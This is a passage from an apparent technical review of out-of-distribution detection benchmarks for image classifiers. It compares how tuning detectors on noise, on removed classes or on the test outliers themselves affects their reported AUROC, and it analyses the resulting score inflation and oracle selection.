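| | FGSM | 89.0 | 79.2 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 81.8 | 84.5 |
| | removed classes | 89.8 | 80.7 | 87.5 | 86.6 | 81.5 | 85.2 |
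| ASH | noise | 77.9 | 79.1 | 87.2 | 87.6 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| | FGSM | 81.0 | 79.2 | 89.4 | 88.6 | 82.4 | 84.1 |
| | removed classes | 79.8 | 79.0 | 88.4 | 88.4 | 82.7 | 83.7 |
| KNN | noise | 92.0 | 81.5 | 87.7 | 71.4 | 71.0 | 80.7 |
| | FGSM | 92.0 | 81.5 | 88.3 | 82.6 | 71.0 | 83.1 |
| | removed classes | 92.0 | 81.6 | 87.5 | 82.6 | 71.3 | 83.0 |
| VRA | noise | 74.5 | 68.7 | 86.1 | 82.3 | 81.0 | 78.5 |
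| | FGSM | 89.0 | 79.1 | 87.7 | 83.2 | 80.4 | 83.9 |
| | removed classes | 89.8 | 80.8 | 88.5 | 85.2 | 81.1 | 85.1 |
| PLF | noise | 86.0 | 67.6 | 81.5 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 79.9 |
| | FGSM | 87.6 | 80.1 | 80.3 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| | removed classes | 89.3 | 80.9 | 87.1 | 86.4 | 80.8 | 84.9 |

Tuning on removed classes works as well as tuning on FGSM images for the three detectors with one constant, with average AUROCs within 0.1 points. For VRA and PLF, removed classes give average AUROCs 1.2 and 2.9 points higher than FGSM images. Compared with noise, removed classes give averages 1.3 points higher for the one-constant detectors, 6.6 for VRA and 5.0 for PLF. Lee and Kang found a similar difference between fitting one constant and fitting more when they measured inflation.

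Tuning on noise can work badly even for a detector with only one constant to set. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, KNN had an AUROC of 63.8% on iNaturalist when tuned on noise, compared with 86.0% when tuned on removed classes.

The largest failure is VRA on CIFAR-10, where tuning on noise gave an AUROC of 72% to 78% on the six test sets and tuning on removed classes gave 86% to 94%. The standard deviations for noise tuning were also large, between 8 and 16 points. This is probably because noise is too easy to tell apart from photographs. If hundreds of settings separate the two perfectly, the search has no basis for choosing between them, and some of those settings work poorly on real outliers.

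Xu and colleagues had tuned VRA on noise without this trouble. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, their version with the added constant reached an average AUROC of 96.9%. The two tests used different networks and partly different outliers, but that can hardly explain a gap of 22 points. The range of the search probably matters more. Xu and colleagues chose from 120 combinations, in which the amount added to the middle features ranged from 0.2 to 0.7, while Mondal and colleagues allowed anything from 0 to 5. A cap of 1.5 worked well on the earlier network, so adding as much as 5 could swamp most of the differences between features. A narrow grid keeps noise tuning away from bad settings, but choosing the grid requires knowing beforehand where the good settings are.

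Mondal and colleagues also count the test sets on which each way of tuning gives the best result. They write that tuning on removed classes is best on all five for PLF with the ImageNet ResNet-50, but their table lists three, which matches the individual results. Tuning on noise does better on Textures (95.4% against 90.3%) and slightly better on OpenImage-O. The table's "Best" column has two errors elsewhere. It includes a win for noise with ASH on ImageNet-200 that none of the individual results support, and it lists one win for removed classes with KNN on MobileNet when there are three.

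With these corrections, tuning on removed classes gives the best result in 22 of 27 tests for PLF, 17 of 27 for VRA and 32 of 81 for the one-constant detectors. Chance alone would give 27 of 81, because three ways of tuning are compared. Some of the wins are also trivial. For KNN, tuning on removed classes is best in all six CIFAR-10 tests, but never by more than 0.07 points.

### Against OpenOOD's real outliers

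Mondal and colleagues also compare removed classes with the real outliers in OpenOOD's validation split. The table shows how many points of AUROC a detector gains or loses when it is tuned on removed classes instead of those outliers.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | far | CIFAR-100 near | far | ImageNet-200 near | far | ImageNet near | far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | +0.4 | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.6 | −1.4 | +0.1 | −1.0 |
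| ASH | +2.7 | +2.2 | +0.2 | −1.3 | −0.4 | −1.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 |
| KNN | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −1.7 | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| VRA | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.1 | −1.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |
| PLF | −3.0 | −2.0 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −3.3 | +1.3 | −3.4 |

(The published far-OOD average for PLF on CIFAR-100 is half a point lower than the individual results imply, so the table uses the individual results.)

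The one-constant detectors lose at most 1.7 points, and ASH gains more than two points on CIFAR-10. VRA loses up to 3.0 points and PLF up to 3.4. Mondal and colleagues conclude that their method can replace real outliers without an appreciable loss of performance.

That is fair for one constant but too generous for VRA and PLF. Both are meant to improve on the plain energy score, which has nothing to tune. Park and colleagues reprint its results on the same four benchmarks, where its AUROC averages 85.4%. VRA and PLF both beat it by 1.9 points when tuned on OpenOOD's outliers. When they are tuned on removed classes, VRA's lead shrinks by about two-thirds, to 0.7 points, and PLF's by about three-quarters, to 0.5. ReAct's lead falls only from 0.9 to 0.7.

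On CIFAR-10, the energy score gets 90.0%, slightly more than ReAct, VRA or PLF tuned on removed classes, and far more than ASH. PLF's search range includes a setting that leaves the features unchanged, so tuning on the removed classes led to a worse setting than making no change.

PLF's gains on near-OOD data may not be real either. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework*, its developers tuned it again on OpenOOD's outliers. Near-OOD AUROC was 83.3% on ImageNet-200 and 78.2% on ImageNet, compared with 82.7% and 78.1% when PLF was tuned on removed classes. The first and second searches tuned the same seven constants on the same kind of outliers, but their results differed by about a point, which is as large as the apparent gain. On far-OOD data, the second search increased PLF's lead over the version tuned on removed classes to about four points.

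In that paper, the group tuned PLF on noise for one ImageNet benchmark, on iSUN for CIFAR, and on the validation split for OpenOOD, rather than on removed classes. Tuning on noise worked well on the ImageNet ResNet-50, where PLF had an average AUROC of 89.4% over eight outlier datasets, compared with 81.0% for the energy score.

### Rankings that depend on the tuning set

Mondal and colleagues report that rankings also change with the choice of real tuning outliers. Their chart shows the mean and standard deviation of each detector's FPR95 over the tuning sets, for a DenseNet-101 and a ResNet-18. The error bars overlap enough that detectors could change rank, but the overlap alone doesn't prove that they do, because a bad tuning set might harm every detector equally.

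On CIFAR-100, KNN ranks first whether the detectors are tuned on noise or on removed classes. The other four rank ASH, ReAct, VRA, PLF after tuning on noise, and in the reverse order after tuning on removed classes. A developer introducing PLF could therefore make it rank last or second of the five by choosing the tuning data, without changing the network or the test images.

Part of this comes from differences in flexibility. On CIFAR-100, ASH's AUROC stays between 79.0% and 79.2% whichever of the three substitutes is used to tune its constant, while PLF's ranges from 67.6% to 80.9%. A flexible detector's performance depends more on how representative the tuning outliers are, so the choice of tuning set tends to decide where it ranks.

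### Retraining, resemblance and transfer

Removing classes requires training many networks: 50 for CIFAR-10, 80 for CIFAR-100, 12 for ImageNet-200, and 30 for each type of network on the full ImageNet. Mondal and colleagues say that each experiment took about 30 minutes on a workstation, but that can hardly include training a ResNet-50 on 700 or more ImageNet classes, which normally takes days on one graphics card. They acknowledge that the amount of computation could be a problem for transformers, large language models and image segmentation.

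AutoFOLD needs no retraining and tuned its one constant nearly as well as FOLD. On four other ImageNet networks, Park and colleagues got an average AUROC of 86.9% with AutoFOLD and 87.0% with FOLD. But deleting a logit doesn't change the image's features, so unlike removing a class from training, it can't provide examples of an unfamiliar image's features for tuning detectors such as ReAct or PLF.

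Removed classes have a different bias. They come from the same collection as the ID data and share its resolution and style, so they are near-OOD data by construction. Tuning on them instead of OpenOOD's outliers makes all five detectors worse on far-OOD data on the two ImageNet benchmarks, while most near-OOD results stay level or improve slightly. Noise has the opposite bias. With PLF on the ImageNet ResNet-50, tuning on noise does 5 points better than tuning on removed classes on Textures, but 9 points worse on SSB-hard (64.5% against 73.8%). The conjecture that hard cases are enough is therefore only roughly true. A mixture of removed classes and noise might do better, at least for detectors with several constants.

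Constants tuned on the reduced networks must also work on the original one. VRA and PLF define their breakpoints as quantiles of the ID features, so the breakpoints can adapt to a new network. ReAct's cap, the amount VRA adds and PLF's slopes are fixed numbers, which may not transfer because a CIFAR-10 network trained on five classes may produce features of a different size from one trained on all ten. Removing fewer classes keeps the networks more alike but makes the outliers less varied.

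The number of removed classes, M, made little difference to most detectors, but PLF's average AUROC on the ImageNet ResNet-50 ranged from 85.1% to 87.3%. The rule for choosing M didn't reliably find good values. On ImageNet-200, the main results for ASH and PLF match those for M = 10, which gave both detectors their lowest test average of the four options. The best M would have raised each average by 0.9 points.

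The random choice of classes adds uncertainty. ImageNet-200 was tested with only three random choices for each M, and the full ImageNet with five. Kirchheim and colleagues had found that five random class splits were too few to rank detectors reliably, and a search over seven constants could be at least as sensitive to which classes are left out.

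## Leaving out a whole outlier dataset to measure the inflation

Most comparisons between detectors tuned with and without the test outliers also change something else. The networks differ between papers, or the detector that isn't tuned on the test outliers uses a default setting that may be bad. Kamoi and Kobayashi avoided this problem, as did Techapanurak and colleagues, but they re-tested only a few existing detectors, so their results don't explain why some scores drop more than others. To find out why, Lee and Kang fit a range of detectors to outliers and measure how much each reported score drops when the fit excludes the test dataset. The smallest detector fits a single constant, and the largest fits 660,000 weights.

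### Two fits and one test

Lee and Kang split the ID evaluation images into halves A and B, and every outlier dataset t into halves t_a and t_b. They then fit the same kind of detector twice, once using A and t_a, and once using A and the first halves of all the other outlier datasets. They test both detectors on B and t_b.

Write w(t) for the AUROC after the first fit (w for "within the dataset") and h(t) for the AUROC after the second (h for "hold-out"). The inflation is the average difference over the set T of outlier datasets:

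I = (1/|T|) Σ_t (w(t) − h(t))

Suppose a benchmark has three outlier datasets, and a detector scores 95%, 90% and 97% on them when fitted on outliers from the same dataset, but 89%, 88% and 96% when fitted on the other two. The differences are 6, 2 and 1 points, so the average inflation is 3 points.

The first fit is same-dataset tuning, and the second is cross-dataset tuning on several datasets at once. A shortage of outliers can't explain the lower cross-dataset scores, because pooling the other datasets usually provides more images. The exception is when SSB-hard is left out, because it is larger than the other four ImageNet outlier datasets combined.

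The experiment covers 11 public ImageNet networks and six architectures for CIFAR-100. Lee and Kang trained each CIFAR-100 architecture three times with different random seeds and averaged the results. The outliers come from OpenOOD's test datasets, five for ImageNet and six for CIFAR-100.

### A score with nothing to fit

The inflation indicates how misleading a reported score is. Judging whether fitting to outliers was worth the effort also requires a good detector that uses no outliers, such as Lee and Kang's VarRatio.

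VarRatio uses the squared distances d_1, …, d_C between an image's features and the C class means, computed as in Mahalanobis++, the detector Müller and Hein introduced. Mahalanobis++ considers only the smallest distance. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, observed that an ID image is usually close to one class mean and far from all the others, while an outlier has no such clear favourite. The distances therefore vary more for ID images. Kim and Yoon add this variance to the score:

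−min_c d_c + α · Var_c(d_c)

They choose the constant α on OpenOOD's validation outliers. VarRatio divides the two quantities instead, which leaves no α to choose:

VarRatio(x) = log Var_c(d_c) − log min_c d_c

(Lee and Kang use the opposite sign.) Suppose one image has distances of 40, 120 and 120, and another has 40, 60 and 60. Mahalanobis++ gives both a score of −40. The variances are 1,422 and 89. Dividing each by the smallest distance, 40, gives ratios of 35.6 and 2.2, so VarRatio ranks the first image as more likely in-distribution.

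The division also solves a problem of scale. Doubling all the features multiplies the squared distances by 4 and their variance by 16, so the best α becomes four times smaller. The same doubling adds an equal constant to every image's VarRatio, so the ranking doesn't change. On two ResNet-50s that differ only in their training recipe, the ratio of the variance to the smallest distance was 24 and 1,651, and the best α was 0.076 and 0.007, respectively. A published α for one ResNet-50 could therefore be ten times too large for another. Kim and Yoon also tried a ratio without α, which slightly beat their tuned version on a ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 88.4% against 88.2%.

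VarRatio averaged 89.1% on ImageNet and 80.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.3% and 79.3% for Mahalanobis++. Most of the ImageNet gain comes from a MobileNet and two older ResNets. On the other eight networks, the gain is at most about half a point.

Both of VarRatio's averages were the highest among 11 detectors. Lee and Kang set the constants for four of the others (GEN, KNN, ViM and ReAct) on the test sets, so VarRatio's lead over those four is, if anything, understated. On the MobileNet, however, the plain energy score got 82.9% and VarRatio 81.5%.

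The power to which VarRatio raises the variance is still a choice. To test how much it matters, Lee and Kang tuned the power and one other constant on the test sets, separately for each ImageNet network. The average rose by only 0.5 points, so hidden tuning of these two numbers can't account for much of VarRatio's performance.

### What survives

The smallest fit sets only α in Kim and Yoon's score. The next combines 13 summary numbers, such as the smallest distance, the variance of the distances, the energy score and the gap between the two largest logits. The largest fits use the network's whole feature vector, which has 512 to 2,048 numbers in the ImageNet networks. A linear fit gives each input one weight, much as the 2018 Mahalanobis detector weights each layer. Lee and Kang also fitted small neural networks to the same inputs.

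The table gives AUROC in percent. The "Reported" values come from fitting within the test dataset, except in the second row, where Lee and Kang chose α on the dataset OpenOOD uses for validation.

| What the outliers determine | ImageNet: reported | held out | inflation | CIFAR-100: reported | held out | inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 0.00 | 80.84 | 80.84 | 0.00 |
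| α, on the validation dataset | 89.40 | 89.41 | −0.02 | 80.74 | 80.73 | 0.01 |
| α, on the test dataset | 89.91 | 89.39 | 0.52 | 82.28 | 80.75 | 1.53 |
| 13 summaries, linear | 92.09 | 90.15 | 1.94 | 85.23 | 80.42 | 4.80 |
| 13 summaries, neural network | 93.37 | 89.84 | 3.53 | 87.62 | 79.77 | 7.85 |
| All features, linear | 98.91 | 91.65 | 7.26 | 94.51 | 74.70 | 19.82 |
| All features, neural network | 99.08 | 91.41 | 7.68 | 94.21 | 74.54 | 19.67 |

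On ImageNet, the linear fit on all features seems to beat VarRatio by 9.8 points, but its lead falls to 2.5 points when the test dataset is left out of the fit, so about three-quarters of the reported gain is inflation. For a single α or 13 weights, inflation accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. Fitting to outliers still helps a little on ImageNet, since every held-out figure is above VarRatio's.

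On CIFAR-100, a developer would have done better to ignore the outliers than to fit a detector to them. Every held-out score is below VarRatio's 80.84%, and the fits with the best reported scores fall furthest below it. The linear fit on all features has a reported score of 94.51% but a held-out score of 74.70%.

The difference is larger at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. On ImageNet, the linear fit on all features has a reported FPR95 of 5.0%, which rises to 35.3% on unfamiliar datasets but is still better than VarRatio's 41.7%. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of fit rises from 26.2% to 79.8%, which is worse than VarRatio's 72.7%.

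The inflation appears on all five ImageNet outlier datasets. For the linear fit on all features, the gaps were 15.1 points on SSB-hard, 7.6 on NINCO, 7.0 on Textures, 3.8 on iNaturalist and 2.8 on OpenImage-O, an average of 7.26. The largest gap was on SSB-hard, a near-OOD dataset, so results on the easy far-OOD datasets can make a fitted detector look more reliable than it is.

### One constant on the validation dataset

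Choosing α on the validation dataset caused no measurable inflation. Lee and Kang conclude that this practice, which Kim and Yoon followed, is sound when tuning one constant, and the table supports their conclusion. The practice also gained little, since the tuned score in the table beat VarRatio by 0.27 points on ImageNet and lost to it by 0.10 on CIFAR-100.

The near-zero result is partly due to the test's design. Lee and Kang chose α on half of OpenImage-O for ImageNet and half of TinyImageNet for CIFAR-100. Each is only one of the five or six test datasets, so α had no unfair advantage on the others. If tuning inflated the result on OpenImage-O by a typical 0.5 points, the average over five datasets would rise by only 0.1 points.

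Lee and Kang add that every larger fit fails. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the larger fits in the table used images from each test dataset in turn. They don't show how 13 weights would perform if fitted once, on a single validation dataset, and then used everywhere. Such a fit might show little inflation by this measure and still detect new outliers badly.

Lee and Kang also tried to choose α without any real outliers, using Mondal and colleagues' method of retraining the classifier without some of its classes. On CIFAR-100 the result was worse than VarRatio, and the chosen α varied by a factor of ten depending on which classes they removed. A developer who removed only one set of classes could therefore choose a very unsuitable α.

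### Which class the outliers resemble

To test whether more parameters cause more inflation, Lee and Kang fitted nine models, with 13 to 540,000 parameters, to the same 13 summaries on ImageNet. From the smallest model to the largest, the reported AUROC rose from 92.1% to 93.4%, the held-out AUROC fell from 90.2% to 89.8%, and the inflation grew from 1.9 to 3.6 points. The linear fit on all features had an inflation of 7.3 points with only about a thousand parameters, so the detector's input must matter more than its number of parameters.

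Lee and Kang's explanation is that some inputs indicate which class an outlier resembles. Suppose a network has the classes dog, cat and truck. Every ID image has a distance of 10 to its own class and 85 to each of the others (these numbers are invented). If each class has the same number of images, the distance to any given class, averaged over all ID images, is 60. Outlier dataset A contains wolves, whose distances to dog, cat and truck are 30, 85 and 85. Dataset B contains tractors, whose distances are 85, 85 and 30.

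Compared with the ID average, the wolves are 30 closer to dog and 25 further from cat and truck. A linear detector fitted to wolves will therefore treat closeness to dog and distance from truck as signs of an outlier. Tractors are far from dog and close to truck, so the detector ranks them as more normal than the average ID image.

Suppose we now sort each image's distances from smallest to largest. The distances become 10, 85, 85 for ID images and 30, 85, 85 for both kinds of outlier. A detector fitted to wolves will also catch tractors, because it can no longer use the wolves' resemblance to dogs.

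Lee and Kang compared linear fits on sorted and unsorted inputs from real networks, using every class distance plus the length of the feature vector. The sorted and unsorted inputs contain the same numbers, and the fits have the same number of weights. Lee and Kang also ran versions with only 13 inputs, each a random combination of the originals. As a second control, they compared the 13 summaries with 13 random combinations of the features. None of the summaries reveals which class is nearest, but combinations of features can.

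| Inputs to the linear fit | ImageNet: held out | inflation | CIFAR-100: held out | inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All distances, sorted | 88.94 | 3.11 | 80.02 | 6.83 |
| All distances, unsorted | 90.11 | 8.33 | 76.12 | 16.83 |
| 13 combinations of sorted distances | 88.52 | 2.27 | 79.70 | 5.65 |
| 13 combinations of unsorted distances | 63.68 | 11.45 | 64.61 | 17.83 |
| 13 summaries | 90.15 | 1.94 | 80.42 | 4.80 |
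| 13 combinations of features | 58.44 | 10.92 | 54.70 | 20.41 |

The unsorted distances gave more inflation than the sorted ones on all 17 networks. This is good evidence for the explanation, because sorting adds no measurements and removes only the class labels.

The second control is weaker because the 13 summaries and the 13 random combinations of features differ in more than whether they reveal the class. The summaries include quantities that researchers designed for detecting outliers, while the random combinations leave out most of what the network computes.

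The random combinations are also poor detectors, which could make their inflation hard to interpret. To address this, Lee and Kang compare two fits that are equally good on unfamiliar CIFAR-100 outliers, both about 4.7 points below VarRatio. Inflation was 4.1 points for the fit that hid the class and 16.8 points for the fit that revealed it.

A detector with a large inflation can still be good. On ImageNet, the fit on all unsorted distances had a much larger inflation than the sorted one, but it also did better on unfamiliar datasets (90.1% against 88.9%). Class information can help detect new outliers, even though it makes the reported score much too high. On CIFAR-100, the unsorted fit did worse than the sorted one.

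Research outside OOD detection provides evidence that a model can recognise which dataset an image came from even if it wasn't trained on that image. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) describes networks trained to tell which of three large, varied image collections a picture came from. They were right for 84.7% of held-out pictures, where guessing would give 33.3%. Those collections were meant to cover almost everything, so telling house numbers from textures should be easy.

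### A length and an angle

Lee and Kang derive a formula for the inflation when the fit is linear. They measure separation by d′, the difference between the average scores of ID images and outliers, divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If the scores follow normal distributions, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Let Δ_t be the difference between the average input for outlier dataset t and the average input for ID images. The best linear fit for dataset t scores images along the direction of Δ_t and reaches a d′ equal to its length, ‖Δ_t‖. The hold-out fit instead uses the average difference for the other datasets. If θ_t is the angle between the two directions, it gets only ‖Δ_t‖ cos θ_t. Subtracting gives

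d′(within) − d′(hold-out) = ‖Δ_t‖ (1 − cos θ_t)

Lengths and angles here take account of how much the inputs vary in each direction, as the Mahalanobis distance does.

For example, a length of 2 corresponds to an AUROC of 92.1%. At that length, a cosine of 0.9 gives the hold-out fit a d′ of 1.8 and an AUROC of 89.8%, while a cosine of 0.4 gives it a d′ of 0.8 and an AUROC of 71.4%. In the example with wolves and tractors, the cosine is 1 for the sorted distances and −0.41 for the unsorted ones (ignoring the adjustment for variation).

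Across the ImageNet experiments, the average cosine was 0.91 for inputs that hide the class and 0.42 for inputs that reveal it. The 13 summaries had an average length of 1.61 and an average cosine of 0.89, while the 13 random combinations of features averaged 0.55 and 0.40. Multiplying each average length by one minus the average cosine gives gaps of 0.18 and 0.33, close to the measured 0.17 and 0.41. The summaries separated outliers from ID images better but had less inflation, because the direction that worked for one dataset mostly worked for the others.

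The formula also explains why the inflation on ImageNet can shrink in AUROC while growing in d′. With random combinations of features, it peaks at 17.4 AUROC points with 128 inputs and falls to 7.3 when the fit uses all the features, but in d′ it keeps rising, from 0.97 to 1.44. AUROC can't exceed 100%, so once the reported score reaches 98.9% it can barely rise, while the held-out score still can. The AUROC figures for the largest fits therefore understate the inflation.

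Over 274 combinations of inputs and ImageNet networks, the predicted and measured inflation had a rank correlation of 0.97. This correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the formula nearly restates what the two linear fits do. The formula describes neural-network fits only by analogy. Its practical use is also limited, because a developer who skips the hold-out test still needs images from the other outlier datasets to compute the angle.

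### Oracle selection

Choosing settings this way already had a name in domain generalization, a neighbouring field where researchers train a classifier on several kinds of image, such as photographs and cartoons, and test it on another kind, such as sketches. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) define oracle selection as choosing the model that does best on validation data from the test domain. They don't consider this a valid way to benchmark, and they ask researchers who do it to label their results as oracle-selection results and limit access to the test domain.

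Their definition of an oracle result includes tuning on validation images that differ from the test images, as long as both come from the same domain. By that standard, the main results for ODIN and the 2018 Mahalanobis detector are oracle results, even though no image was used for both tuning and testing. Lee and Kang follow the rule by marking the four rival detectors they tuned on the test sets.

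Oracle selection helped less in domain generalization than the larger fits in Lee and Kang's table would suggest. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose from 20 random settings per algorithm. Ordinary training averaged 68.9% accuracy with oracle selection and 67.0% when they chose the settings on validation images from the training domains. It averaged 63.8% when they chose by leaving out one training domain at a time, which is closer to Lee and Kang's hold-out fit. Most of that shortfall came from a single artificial dataset of coloured digits.

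Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured the advantage of oracle selection on four groups of three test domains. The advantage was 0.07 to 1.26 accuracy points when each domain had its own settings, and 35% to 79% smaller when all three domains shared one setting. This supports OpenOOD's rule that a detector must keep the same constants on every test set.

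The figures are also similar in size to the inflation from tuning a single α, although they measure accuracy rather than AUROC. In both fields, choosing a few settings on the test domain seems to add, on average, at most a point or two. The very large numbers come from fitting hundreds of weights.

### The number of datasets and the older detectors

The inflation depends on how many other outlier datasets the hold-out fit uses. Lee and Kang varied this number for the linear fits on all distances. With the unsorted distances on ImageNet, the inflation was 13.7 points when the hold-out fit used one other dataset and 8.3 when it used four. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 25.9 points with one dataset to 16.8 with five. The sorted distances had less inflation, which also fell with more datasets, and the inflation was still falling when the fit used all the other datasets in the benchmarks.

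The figures in the main table therefore describe developers who have four or five varied outlier datasets. Someone who tunes on one dataset, as in OD-test, should expect a larger loss. OD-test's binary classifier, which fell to 68% accuracy on a third dataset, learned from a single outlier dataset and could use the whole image. A developer with 20 datasets would probably lose less, but we can't tell how much less from Lee and Kang's results.

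Few published detectors fit outliers as freely as those in the last rows of the table. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*, Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) combine up to four of 28 existing scores. They fit the combined detector to ID images alone and use outliers only to choose which scores to include. They choose on half of OpenOOD's test outliers and report the result on the other half. The best combinations beat the best single detector by up to 4.5 points of AUROC.

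Some of that gain may be inflation. The search picked different combinations for near-OOD and far-OOD data, so no one combination achieves all the best results. But choosing a few scores from a list gives much less freedom than fitting a weight to every feature, and most of the scores don't show which class an image resembles. The inflation is therefore probably closer to that of the 13 summaries than to 20 points. Novello and colleagues also chose combinations using separate proxy outliers that OpenOOD supplies, and many of those combinations still outperformed the single detectors.

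Lee and Kang didn't rerun ODIN or the 2018 version of the Mahalanobis detector, so their figures don't show how much the early papers' results were inflated. Their explanation also doesn't fully fit that Mahalanobis detector. Its layer weights apply to the distance to the nearest class at each layer, and those distances don't indicate which class is nearest. By Lee and Kang's account, its inflation should be moderate, but its AUROC fell by 22 points on average when Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned it on SVHN and tested it on TinyImageNet and LSUN.

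Tuning on just one dataset explains part of this. On CIFAR-100, the inflation was 10.5 points even for the sorted distances when the hold-out fit used a single other dataset. The rest may come from the early layers, which respond to properties such as sharpness and texture. An outlier dataset can produce recognisable features in those layers without resembling any particular class. Lee and Kang's main experiments use features from the penultimate layer, so they would mostly miss this.
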